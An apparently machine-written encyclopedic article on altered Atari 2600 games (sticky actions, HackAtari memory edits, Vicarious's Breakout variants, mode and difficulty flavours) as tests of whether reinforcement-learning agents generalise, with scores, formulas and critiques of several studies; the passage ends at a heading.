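# Modified Atari environments, including Toybox, as tests of reinforcement-learning agents

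## Atari games as a benchmark and the reasons to alter them

Modified Atari environments are altered versions of video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Researchers use them to find out what a game-playing program has learned. The program, or agent, learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions, receives a reward for some of them, and adjusts itself to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers usually train an agent on an original game and then score it on that same game. A high score may reflect a good grasp of the game, but it may also come from a memorised routine or from reliance on a cue on the screen that happens to coincide with the right move. One way to distinguish between these explanations is to change the game and watch what the trained agent does.

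Most of this work builds on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling introduced in 2013. The ALE runs the original games in an emulator, software that imitates the console, and lets another program send the joystick inputs.

### How an agent plays

At each step the agent receives an observation, normally the 210-by-160-pixel screen image, and picks one of up to 18 actions. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, part of the current ALE documentation, lists these as the nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. The emulator then advances the game and returns the change in score as the reward. An episode runs from the reset to the end of the game, and the agent's score is the sum of its rewards.

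Researchers usually put some processing between the game and the agent, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual steps. Frame skipping repeats each chosen action for four or five frames, so the agent decides less often. Frame stacking gives the agent the last few frames together (usually four, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels), because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Many agents also train on a clipped score, in which every reward becomes −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign. Clipping makes it easier to use the same settings on every game, but it also means that a Breakout brick worth seven points counts the same in training as a brick worth one. If an agent trained this way shows no preference for the more valuable bricks, that is not evidence that it failed to learn what its training rewarded.

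Agents are usually trained for 200 million frames, which Machado and colleagues equate to about 38 days of play at the console's normal speed. Training produces a policy, the learned rule that picks an action from an observation. Four training algorithms recur in the experiments on altered games.

DQN (deep Q-network, from 2015) trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, meaning the future reward it leads to, with later rewards counting for less:

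$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i-1}R_{t+i} \;\middle|\; S_t=s,\ A_t=a\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $R$ the reward and $\gamma$ a discount just below 1. After each move, the algorithm shifts its estimate for that move towards $R_{t+1}+\gamma\max_a \tilde q(S_{t+1},a)$. This is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, as predicted by an older copy of the network, $\tilde q$. The agent then mostly plays the action with the highest estimate.

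A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely when the result is better than a second component, the critic, predicted. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) works similarly but limits how much one update can change the policy. IMPALA runs many copies of the agent in parallel, which send their experience to a central learner that corrects for the copies' slightly outdated policies.

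None of the four contains rules for a particular game. The ALE tests generality in the sense that one algorithm learns each of dozens of games from scratch, producing a separate policy specialized for each one.

### Four games that recur

In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks worth one, four or seven points each. The player has five balls and, under Atari's rules, reaches the maximum of 864 points by destroying two successive walls. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* also mentions the well-known trick of breaking through the wall so that the ball hits the bricks from behind.

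Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player walks along the lines of a grid, scores for each new stretch and each completed box, and loses a life when they touch a patrolling enemy. According to the 1983 manual, available as AtariAge's *AMIDAR*, the enemies move faster than the player, but the player can press a button to pass through them for a moment, up to four times per life. When the player colours the four corner boxes, the enemies briefly turn into chickens, which the player can catch for extra points.

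In Space Invaders, the player moves a laser cannon sideways along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of invaders. The rows at the back are worth more points. The invaders also shoot, and shields between the two sides block shots from both. The game ends when the player runs out of lives or the invaders reach Earth, according to the Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders*.

Pong is a simplified form of table tennis. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* describes a version in which the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. Each side scores by getting the ball past the other's paddle. A full game goes to 21 points, and researchers report the agent's score minus the computer's, which ranges from −21 to 21.

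### What a score leaves open

In the original ALE, every episode of a game began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore do well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. This lack of variation made it a bigger problem that agents were trained and tested on the same game.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of everything it has tried, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally deviates at random in search of a better one. After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix to DQN's 3,501, and 1,432 in Space Invaders to DQN's 673. It is not a good player in general, and in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it scored about 1 to DQN's 32 or so. But if the score measures skill at responding to the game,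 a method that in effect replays a recording should not beat DQN in any game.

The first remedies varied how each game started. Some researchers began each test episode with a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing. This has no effect in Freeway, and every game is as predictable as before once the agent starts to act. Others started the agent from positions sampled from a human's game. This put the agent in quite different situations, but it makes scores hard to compare, since an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer reach 21. Machado and colleagues also note that methods like the Brute still do well under both schemes.

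They proposed sticky actions instead. If the agent chooses action $a$ at time $t$, the emulator executes

$$A_t=\begin{cases}a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma\end{cases}$$

with $\varsigma = 0.25$. A quarter of the time, then, the previous action runs for one more frame. A new command arrives at least one frame late with probability 1/4 and at least two frames late with probability 1/16, and no memorised sequence stays in step with the game for long. The value is not arbitrary: the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* gives it as the highest at which human testers noticed no lag.

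With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's scores changed much less, from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. So DQN's policies do respond to the screen, at least in the games tested. Sticky actions are still not universal. The Farama Foundation keeps two families of ALE environments available by default, and the one it calls the most popular sets the repeat probability to zero.

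Sticky actions do not test which part of the screen the agent responds to. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent that watches the paddle can play about as well as one that watches the ball. The paddle is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action during training but is not what makes the action right. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes Pong agents that rely on this shortcut. Random starts and sticky actions do not expose it, because the computer's paddle still follows the ball whatever the start and however late the agent's moves arrive. Exposing it requires altering the game to break the link between paddle and ball.

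Machado and colleagues recommend choosing an algorithm's settings on a few games and reporting results on the rest, which guards against tuning the algorithm to the whole collection. But this doesn't test a policy on anything new, because the algorithm still trains from scratch on each held-back game before being scored on it.

### Changing the picture and changing the game

A researcher can change a game's state, its rules, or how it draws the state on the screen. The state $s_t$ is the set of facts about the game at time $t$, such as positions, speeds and the number of bricks left. The rules can be written as a probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ of the next state given the current state and the action $a_t$. The image on the screen is a function of the state, $g(s_t)$.

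Painting all the cars in Freeway black, for example, changes only $g$. The cars' positions and movements stay the same, so the right action at every moment is unchanged. If the score falls, the cause is how the agent interprets the image, provided that the new colours do not hide something a player needs to see.

To change $s_t$, an experimenter pauses the game, removes a brick or shifts an enemy, and lets play continue under the same rules. The right action may now be different, and the experimenter checks whether the agent finds it. An agent that fails in a state it could have met in training is more clearly defective than one that fails in a state ordinary play could never produce, though tests with unreachable states can still reveal what the agent relies on.

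Changing $p$ goes further. If the ball in Breakout drifts sideways, an agent trained on straight flight has learned to predict its path incorrectly, and any player can be expected to lose some points. Several researchers therefore prefer simplifications, which are variations that should be no harder for a person who knows the original game. For example, stopping all the traffic in Freeway changes the rules, but a person who can cross between moving cars should have no trouble when the cars are still.

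These categories are easier for the researcher to distinguish than for the agent, because an agent that plays from pixels receives a changed state only as a changed picture. If it fails after a brick has moved, it may have misread the scene, or it may have read the scene correctly and chosen a bad action. Testing a single alteration rarely shows which. Most of the experiments are zero-shot tests, in which the agent gets no further training on the variation, so they measure how well it plays with what it has already learned and not how quickly it could adapt.

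### Three ways to alter a game

The easiest way to alter an Atari game is to use the variations already on its cartridge. The Atari 2600 had switches for game mode and difficulty, and the ALE has let researchers set them since version 0.6.0. Breakout has twelve modes and two difficulties. In one of the games described in Atari's rules, the wall stays invisible until the ball hits it, and in another the ball keeps going through the bricks. These variations have an advantage as tests because the original designers made them for human players, and no researcher chose them to make an agent fail. But researchers get only the variations the designers included. Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge have a single setting each. The Farama Foundation's *Amidar* lists one mode and two difficulties for that game, and according to the manual, the harder one replaces five slow enemies with six faster ones. If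 an agent does worse there, a researcher cannot tell whether the number of enemies or their speed caused the drop.

A more precise method is to overwrite the emulated console's memory while the game runs. The Atari 2600 had only 128 bytes of working memory, so researchers can work out by inspection what many of the bytes do. HackAtari, a collection of altered games, works this way. In Freeway, Delfosse and colleagues found the colours of the cars in memory cells 77 to 86 and their movement in cells 33 to 43. Setting the first group to zero turns every car black, and setting the second group to equal values makes the cars drive in line. The rest of the game is unchanged, so researchers can test agents that others trained on the ordinary ALE.

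Memory edits can fail because the game's own program keeps writing to the same memory. Pong stores the position of the computer's paddle in cells 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the program doesn't use the new value and replaces it on the next step. Other features aren't stored in the working memory at all. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) give the example of the ladders in the platform game Kangaroo, which have fixed positions that memory edits can't change. They judge that memory edits mostly disable existing features, such as the monkeys in the same game, and seldom create new ones.

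The remaining option is to rewrite the game from scratch, as Toybox does for three games and JAXtari does for a much larger suite. With the source code, a researcher can change any rule, layout or picture, and can stop the game at any frame, edit the state and resume. But a rewritten game can only closely imitate the original. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *TOYBOX*, note that the source code of the Atari games is not available and that even the manuals are unreliable (the one for Breakout refers to a row of bricks that does not exist). The makers of a rewritten game therefore have to show that agents learn about as well on it as on the ALE.

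Small differences in timing or randomness can disrupt a trained agent's play, so the JAXtari team does not expect policies to carry over between simulators. An agent for a rewritten game normally has to be trained on that game. Its failures are then evidence about the training algorithm, and only indirectly about any agent known for its ALE scores.

### Where the scores stand, and why Atari persists

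On the unaltered games the headline numbers are very high. Researchers usually report a human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%:

$$100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human reference on all 57 games of the standard set, but that reference is low. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reported that, on a scale where the reference is 100%, the median human world record was about 4,400%. The median for Rainbow, an improved DQN that was then the leading agent, was roughly 200%. Measured against the records, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it fell to 2.6% with sticky actions and the other stricter rules that Machado and colleagues had recommended. Agents have improved a great deal since 2019, so the gap to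 the records is out of date, but a score above the reference is still not enough to call an agent "superhuman".

By October 2026, Delfosse and colleagues accepted that agents had reached superhuman aggregate scores on the ALE, but still described it as "far from being solved". They pointed to agents that fail when someone recolours a game or makes it easier.

Researchers still use games from the 1970s and 1980s partly because outsiders designed them for people, with no theory of machine learning to confirm. A researcher who builds a test world from scratch can easily build the result into it. The computing requirements are also manageable. Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a week on one graphics processor to train an agent on one game, which was slow but within reach of a university group, and the JAXtari team reports training runs of 100 million steps in under an hour. Tosch and colleagues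 add that proper testing of agents still turns up surprises, even in seemingly solved games such as Breakout and Space Invaders.

Familiarity especially matters when a game is altered. Almost anyone who has played Breakout can tell immediately whether a given change should make a difference, and can play the altered version to check.

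## Breakout with moved paddles, added obstacles and new backgrounds

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports an early and much-cited test of this kind. Researchers at Vicarious, an AI company in California, wrote a simplified Breakout, trained a standard deep agent on it, and then changed the layout. With the paddle a few pixels higher, the agent averaged 0.6 points, while Vicarious's own program, a schema network, averaged 41.

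The deep agent used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which parallel copies of the agent update a shared network without waiting for each other. A2C is a later variant of A3C.

### The altered versions and their scores

In Vicarious's game the player gains points by hitting bricks and loses points by letting the ball past the paddle. Kansky and colleagues tested these versions:

- Offset paddle: the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
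- Middle wall: a wall in the middle of the screen blocks the ball, so the player has to aim around it.
- Random target: when the ball hits any brick in a group, the whole group vanishes and reappears somewhere else.
- Juggling: there are three balls and no bricks, so the best possible score is zero.
- Half negative bricks: bricks of some colours cost a point, and they fill one half of the wall.

| Version | A3C, pixels only | A3C, pixels and object labels | Schema network |
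|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 ± 6.2 |
| Offset paddle | 0.6 ± 20.1 | 11.1 ± 17.4 | 41.4 ± 6.3 |
| Middle wall | 9.6 ± 17.4 | 8.0 ± 14.6 | 35.2 ± 12.2 |
| Random target | 6.8 ± 5.0 | 6.9 ± 6.2 | 21.4 ± 5.0 |
| Juggling | −39.4 ± 14.6 | −17.5 ± 17.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| Half negative bricks | −3.8 ± 7.6 | 1.6 ± 6.4 | 5.8 ± 4.3 |

Failure with the offset paddle is the hardest to excuse, because the game requires the same skill as before. Juggling is a much harsher test because it puts three balls in play, which never happens in ordinary Breakout. An agent could be good at the normal game without knowing which ball to save first.

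For the half-negative version, both programs first trained on walls of randomly mixed good and bad bricks. An agent that had learned which colours reduce the score should then aim for the good half. A3C showed no preference, but this is the weakest of the results because the gap between the schema network and the better A3C agent is smaller than the standard deviation of either.

The comparison has other problems. Kansky and colleagues gave no A3C score for the standard game, so nobody can calculate how much the agent's score dropped on the altered versions. A3C also trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the usual amount on the ALE, though on a simpler game. On the other hand, the A3C figures for the first four altered versions average only the best two of five training runs, which raises its reported scores, and the schema network had trained on a smaller board than any it played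 on in these tests.

A companion post, Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), does give a baseline, for a home-made Space Invaders with a maximum of 50 points. When the shields were 3% higher than in the original, A3C's score fell from 44.2 to 34.5 and the schema network's from 46.5 to 45.4. A3C did far worse with a single invader left on the screen, scoring 6.9, slightly less than random play.

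### How a schema network represents objects and causes

A3C chooses actions directly from the pixels, while a schema network learns rules about how the game works and uses them to plan.

It starts from a list of entities, which a separate vision system has to supply. In these experiments every pixel of every object was an entity, with a position and a label for the part it belonged to. There were 53 possible labels: 21 for parts of a brick, 30 for parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball.

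A schema is a rule that predicts one fact about an entity, or a reward, at the next moment. Its conditions are facts about that entity and its neighbours, sometimes together with an action. One schema might predict that the paddle will move left if the player presses left and the space beside it is empty. All the conditions have to hold:

$$\phi^k = \mathrm{AND}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_H,\,a)$$

where each $\alpha$ is a fact such as "there is a brick here" and $a$ is the action, if the rule needs one. Several schemas can predict the same fact $\alpha'$, and any one of them is enough:

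$$\alpha' = \mathrm{OR}(\phi^1,\dots,\phi^Q,\,\Lambda)$$

The last term, $\Lambda$, applies to positions. It keeps an object where it is when no schema predicts a move.

To learn the schemas, the program searches its recorded play for a rule that never makes a false prediction and accounts for as many unexplained events as possible. It then removes unnecessary conditions from the rule and looks for the next one. Ideally, this leaves a reward rule that includes the brick's colour but not the ball's speed. The rules refer to relative positions and apply anywhere on the screen, so they still hold when the paddle is moved up.

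The program chooses actions by running the rules forward to find rewards that might be reachable, then working backwards from the earliest one to the actions that would produce it. If that fails, it tries the next reward. It also looks for ways to avoid predicted penalties. In juggling there are no rewards, so it works backwards from the earliest predicted penalty, which means moving the paddle toward the lowest falling ball.

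The schema network's results depend on a good deal of prior information that the pixel agent did not have. The network's input identified which pixels were the ball, and its designers built in the assumptions that causes are local and that objects stay put unless something moves them. Its learning method also needed a game without randomness.

Kansky and colleagues partly controlled for the difference by giving a second A3C agent 34 extra image layers, four marking the type of object at each pixel and 30 marking parts of the paddle. As the table shows, this agent did better with the offset paddle and in juggling, but no better with the middle wall or the random target. In the paper, they take the result as a sign that object input can help deep agents, whereas the company called the improvement minor in its post. The labels alone probably don't explain most of the gap. But the experiment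 doesn't show which other parts of the schema network do, because it tested rule learning, built-in assumptions and planning only in combination.

Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020) independently got a similar result on a small scale. In *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, they extended the method and trained it on a version of Breakout with 36 points to win. Without further training, it scored about as well when they added a second ball. It still needed an object label for every pixel, and it sometimes left bricks standing because the remaining rewards were too far in the future for its planner to find.

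Learning the objects and the rules together, from pixels alone, has turned out to be hard, although Vicarious thought that extracting the objects from Atari images was not a hard vision problem. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examines five agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what happens next in the game. The agents play well, but in their models' predictions the ball or a paddle can vanish, or the ball can turn around in mid-air.

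### Shapes added to the picture

Most of Vicarious's versions changed the state or the rules of the game. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, left both alone and drew shapes on the Breakout screen. Their A3C agent had trained for 43 million frames and scored 302 on the ordinary game. On the altered screens it scored almost nothing:

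| Added to the picture | Score, no further training | Score with translated picture |
|---|---|---|
| A brick-sized rectangle in a fixed place | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves between three places | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines in the background | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left | 0 | 338 |

They then tried fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the old network on the new screen. The four set-ups they compared differed in which layers they froze and which they reset to random values. None learned faster than a network trained from scratch, and some learned more slowly. With the added rectangle, networks trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while the fine-tuned ones struggled to pass 200 in the same 60 million frames. The scores of the networks trained from scratch also show that this variation was playable. The green lines are a less clean test because they hid part of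 the ball in some frames.

The translated scores come from a different approach. Gamrian and Goldberg left the agent as it was and trained a second network to redraw each new screen as an ordinary Breakout screen. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator draws images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Nobody had matching pairs of old and new screens, so they trained two generators, $G_1$ from new to old and $G_2$ from old to new, and required that a round trip return the original image:

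$$G_2(G_1(t)) = t, \qquad G_1(G_2(s)) = s$$

for a new screen $t$ and an old screen $s$. The agent then chose its actions from $G_1(t)$. The translator needed about 100,000 frames of the new game, which an untrained agent could collect, against the tens of millions needed to retrain.

Because the policy had not changed, the recovery is fairly good evidence that the agent could still play Breakout and that the extra shapes had disrupted its processing of the screen. The recovery does not show that the agent processes the ordinary screen sensibly, because the translator only restores the kind of image the agent trained on.

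The translated scores are also somewhat optimistic. Each comes from one test game, and Gamrian and Goldberg used game scores to pick the best version of the translator. The type of GAN mattered a lot, and in a separate comparison on the rectangle screen, their preferred GAN scored 399 while a popular alternative scored 26. Even the good translators sometimes smeared bricks or left the ball out of the image.

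The method did less well on Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game whose later levels have different scenery and narrower or more winding roads. An agent trained on level 1 scored 0 on each of the next three levels. Translation raised these scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050, compared with over 10,000 on level 1. They fell short partly because the translator redrew the colourful bonus cars as red ones, which the agent had learned to avoid.

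Not every change of picture is so destructive. When Delfosse and colleagues gave all the cars in Freeway the same colour, the average score of their PPO agents fell from 31.4 to 24.6, a clear loss but not a collapse. The choice of agent matters too. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested a range of agents on altered versions of 17 games, some with new colours and some with changed play. Every type of agent did worse overall, but by different amounts, and IMPALA still averaged above the human reference. (Agents that receive objects instead of pixels hardly react to new colours.)

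### Videos behind the game

In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) tried to give Atari screens some of the visual clutter of the real world. They took 16 games with mostly black backgrounds and replaced the black pixels with videos of driving cars.

Zhang and colleagues trained their agents with the altered picture from the beginning, unlike the other agents in this section. Their experiment therefore measures how well an agent can learn in front of a distracting background, and gives little evidence of how it copes with a change made after training. They also drew the training and test backgrounds from the same 840 videos, so the test could not detect whether an agent had memorised them.

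They trained PPO, A2C, DQN and ACKTR, a relative of A2C that limits the size of each update. With video backgrounds, the agents failed completely in some games and lost only a little in others. For four games, the researchers also tested random noise as the background. Scores were generally best on black, lower with noise and worst with video. In Amidar, PPO and ACKTR scored almost as well with noise as without it but far worse with video, so randomness alone can't explain the drop. The moving shapes in a video are plausibly harder than noise to tell apart from the game's moving objects.

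A small drop may mean that the agent is ignoring the image. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on simulated robots and found that PPO and A2C learned equally good policies when the whole image was noise. The agents had learned a sequence of movements that worked without using the image, much as the Brute did in Atari. The researchers suspected something similar in the Atari games where video did little harm, but they did not run the pure-noise test there.

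Researchers still use video backgrounds, now mostly with simulated robots, and the training and test videos no longer overlap. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) tests agents on 30 videos not used in training. As the number of training videos grew, scores on those videos fell, while scores on the test videos rose and then levelled off. This is consistent with agents partly memorising the videos when they train on only a few.

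These failures are also better understood, at least for agents like DreamerV3, which learn partly by reconstructing the images they see. In *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV3's reconstructions kept the details of the background video but left out the robot's body. *StarWM* (2026) separates two possible causes, the video's clutter and its smooth motion, by playing the frames either in order or shuffled. Shuffling keeps the clutter but removes the smooth motion.

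Plain backgrounds can also cause trouble. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), a recent world model called LeWM performed fairly well with recoloured objects in a block-moving task, but a new background colour or camera angle lowered its success rate to close to the 48% achieved by random actions.

### Limits of one-off versions

Vicarious later released its games as a fixed list of seven, the ones above plus one with moving obstacles, in *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*. Testing an agent at one raised paddle height can show that it fails there, but not whether its score declines gradually as the paddle rises or collapses at the first pixel. These two patterns would suggest quite different things about what the agent had learned.

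The game was also Vicarious's own, so its scores are not comparable with those from the ALE. Gamrian and Goldberg, and Zhang and colleagues, both kept the original games but changed only how they looked. Visual changes cannot test whether an agent aims at a particular brick. That requires editing the wall, as Tosch and colleagues later did by clearing all but one brick from a column and repeating this for every brick.

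None of the three early studies measured how people played the altered games. It was reasonable to guess that people would cope, especially with a rectangle in the background, but this is less obvious for three balls at once. Delfosse and colleagues later tested human players on altered games, along with agents trained on the altered version from the start.

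## The games' own mode and difficulty switches

Atari's own mode and difficulty switches vary the games in ways that no researcher chose. Until 2017, the ALE ran every game in its default setting. Machado and colleagues then made all the single-player modes and difficulties available, and called each combination of the two a flavour. Of the 60 games they list, 12 have only one flavour. Asteroids has the most, with 33 modes and two difficulties.

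Machado and colleagues had transfer in mind, which means using what an agent learned on one task to do better on another. Training on one game sometimes makes an agent slower to learn a different one. They expected this to happen less between flavours of the same game, because the flavours have so much in common.

### What a switch changes

*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) describes the switches most thoroughly. It breaks three games down into the separate changes their designers had combined.

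In Freeway, the player has 2 minutes and 16 seconds to get a chicken across ten lanes of traffic as many times as possible. The modes set how dense the traffic is and whether each vehicle keeps a constant speed. The difficulty switch determines whether a chicken that gets hit goes back one lane or all the way to the kerb.

Space Invaders has five on/off settings, which give 32 flavours. The shields can move, the invaders' bombs can zigzag or fall faster, and the invaders can be invisible until the player hits one, which briefly reveals the rest. The difficulty switch widens the player's cannon, making it easier to hit.

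Besides the standard game, Breakout has "Timed Breakout", in which the player clears a single wall as fast as possible, and "Breakthru", in which the ball goes through the bricks. In variants of these games, the player can steer the ball in flight, can catch it, or has to play against an invisible wall. The difficulty switch makes the paddle a quarter narrower.

In H.E.R.O., the player descends through mine shafts to rescue trapped miners, and the modes start the game at later, more complicated levels. The rules stay the same, so a good enough player would reach these levels in the default game.

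### DQN on thirteen flavours

Jesse Farebrother, Marlos Machado and Michael Bowling (2018) used 13 flavours of these four games in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They trained DQN on each game's default flavour for 50 million frames, with sticky actions, then tested it on the other nine flavours without further training. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each of the nine for the same number of frames. Scores are averages over five runs, and those over 30 are rounded here to whole numbers, except in Freeway.

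| Flavour | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, regularised | Trained from scratch on the flavour | Regularised, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, heavier traffic with trucks | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, the same, and hits send the chicken to the kerb | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, random speeds | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| H.E.R.O., later start | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 4,105 |
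| H.E.R.O., still later start | 34 | 30 | 326 | 211 |
| Breakout, invisible wall | 43 | 31 | 68 | 96 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 1,034 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and wide cannon | 140 | 146 | 699 | 920 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and invisible invaders | 179 | 290 | 518 | 583 |

Freeway with random speeds shows why the agents trained from scratch are needed. In the default game, DQN makes about 32 crossings after 50 million frames, going by Machado and colleagues' scores for the same algorithm. An agent trained on the default game makes about 16 when the speeds are random. Some of that loss could simply mean that random traffic is harder to cross. But an agent trained on random traffic makes about 30 crossings, so the drop splits roughly like this:

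$$\underbrace{32-16}_{\text{total drop}} \;=\; \underbrace{(32-30)}_{\text{harder game}} \;+\; \underbrace{(30-16)}_{\text{failure to transfer}}$$

Most of the loss comes from what the agent learned, or failed to learn, in the default game.

In the Space Invaders flavour with moving shields, a DQN agent trained with fixed shields scored only 259, while one trained with moving shields scored 754. Machado and colleagues reported 687 for DQN on the default game, so the moving shields do not seem to make the game harder for DQN.

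The comparison is much less useful for Freeway with heavier traffic. The transferred agents had a zero-shot score of 0.2, but the agents trained from scratch averaged only 4.8, with a standard deviation of 9.3. That spread would result if one of the five runs learned to cross the road and the other four scored almost nothing. When hits also sent the chicken back to the kerb, the agents trained from scratch scored zero, no better than the transferred agents. On these two rows, the zero-shot score alone is therefore weak evidence of overspecialisation.

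### Regularisation and fine-tuning

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling suspected that DQN was overfitting, meaning that it learned details of the default flavour that do not hold elsewhere. Other areas of machine learning usually counter this with regularisation, which makes it harder for a network to fit such details. Researchers seldom used it in deep reinforcement learning at the time, perhaps because they trained and tested on the same game, where overfitting does no visible harm.

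They used two forms of it. The first, $\ell_2$ regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights to the error that training minimises:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(y_i, f(X_i;\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $f(X_i;\theta)$ is its prediction for example $i$, and $L$ measures how far that prediction is from the target $y_i$. In DQN the predictions are the action values, and the targets come from the reward and the older copy of the network. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the penalty. The second form, dropout, sets each unit to zero with probability $p$ during training, so that the network can't rely on just a few units.

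The regularised scores in the table come from agents trained with both, so they do not separate the two effects. Zero-shot scores rose on seven of the nine flavours, although the gain was tiny for the wide cannon in Space Invaders. They fell in Breakout and in the harder version of H.E.R.O. The gains in Freeway are real, but on the flavour with random speeds the agent still made about nine fewer crossings than one trained on that flavour.

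Regularisation mattered more for fine-tuning. In Freeway with heavier traffic, the ordinary agent reached 2.9 crossings after 10 million further frames on the new flavour, while the regularised agent reached 20.2. By 50 million frames the ordinary agent had largely caught up, with 22.5 crossings to the regularised agent's 25.4. Agents trained from scratch reached about 7.5 after 100 million frames, the same total training as the fine-tuned agents had received by then.

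So the default game had taught the agents something useful about crossing a road in heavy traffic, even though they scored almost nothing there at first. A zero-shot score near zero shows only that the policy as a whole doesn't work, and some of what the agent learned may still have carried over. Rusu and colleagues explain why a value-based agent such as DQN might be especially prone to this. An action's value depends on all the rewards that follow, so a change to one part of a game can alter the correct values everywhere else. In Freeway, heavier traffic in the far lanes lowers the value of stepping off the near kerb, even though nothing has changed there.

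Elsewhere the benefit of fine-tuning was smaller than it appears in the table, because the fine-tuned agents had trained for 100 million frames in total. In Space Invaders with moving shields, agents trained from scratch for the same number of frames scored about 980, close to the fine-tuned agents' 1,034.

### When the flavour is harder

The designers meant the modes to challenge people who had already learned the basic game, and several manuals include advice to start with that game and move on. Because the other modes are meant to be harder, an agent could understand the default game perfectly well and still score less on most of them. This is the main weakness of the switches as a test of what an agent has learned. Some modes also change the best strategy. In Breakthru, for example, the ball doesn't bounce off bricks, so tunnelling behind the wall is no use.

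Rusu and colleagues examined this more systematically, with all 72 flavours of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They used Rainbow-IQN, a version of Rainbow that estimates the whole range of future rewards an action might lead to instead of only the average. They trained an "expert" from scratch on each flavour for 200 million steps and reported each transferred agent's score on a flavour as a percentage of the expert's score on that flavour.

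The experts' scores varied a great deal between flavours in Space Invaders and Breakout, but less in Freeway, so raw scores are a poor guide to transfer. It was also hard to predict which changes would cause trouble. Invisible invaders made a large difference to the experts, but an invisible wall in Breakout made almost none, possibly because a player who keeps the ball in play will clear many bricks without aiming at them.

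Agents transferred zero-shot from the default game usually did worse than the local expert, but often well enough that Rusu and colleagues called the amount of transfer surprising. They used analysis of variance, a statistical test of whether groups differ by more than chance would explain, to find which switches mattered. The wider cannon in Space Invaders, the choice of rules in Breakout and the density of traffic in Freeway affected the transferred agents most. The combined effect of two changes was also not simply the sum of their separate effects.

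That analysis used raw scores, so differences in difficulty could again affect the results, but comparing it with the same analysis of the experts helps account for them. Freeway's difficulty switch had no detectable effect on agents that trained with it from scratch, but it did affect agents that had trained only on the default game. Rainbow-IQN can learn to handle the extra penalty for being hit, but the default agents had not fully learned to do so. The effect was small next to that of traffic, and policies generally transferred well between the two difficulty settings. The wider cannon is more striking because it changes so little of what a player sees.

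A transferred agent can score over 100% relative to the experts without playing especially well, because the experts themselves may be weak. Timed Breakout has the same ball and paddle physics as standard Breakout, but the screen shows the time in place of the score. Rainbow-IQN learned it surprisingly badly from scratch, and agents that had trained on standard Breakout beat the Timed Breakout experts at it. The differences between flavours may also look more certain than they are, because the three agents behind each expert average were the best three from a search over training settings, not three repeats of the same set-up.

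Comparing an agent with an expert also doesn't show how well a person would do. The expert has had 200 million steps to find the best strategy for the new flavour, while a person switching from the default game has had no practice at it. Neither Farebrother, Machado and Bowling nor Rusu and colleagues tested human players, and the manuals are evidence only of what the designers expected. Later researchers avoided part of this problem by testing agents on simplified games.

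### Training on many flavours

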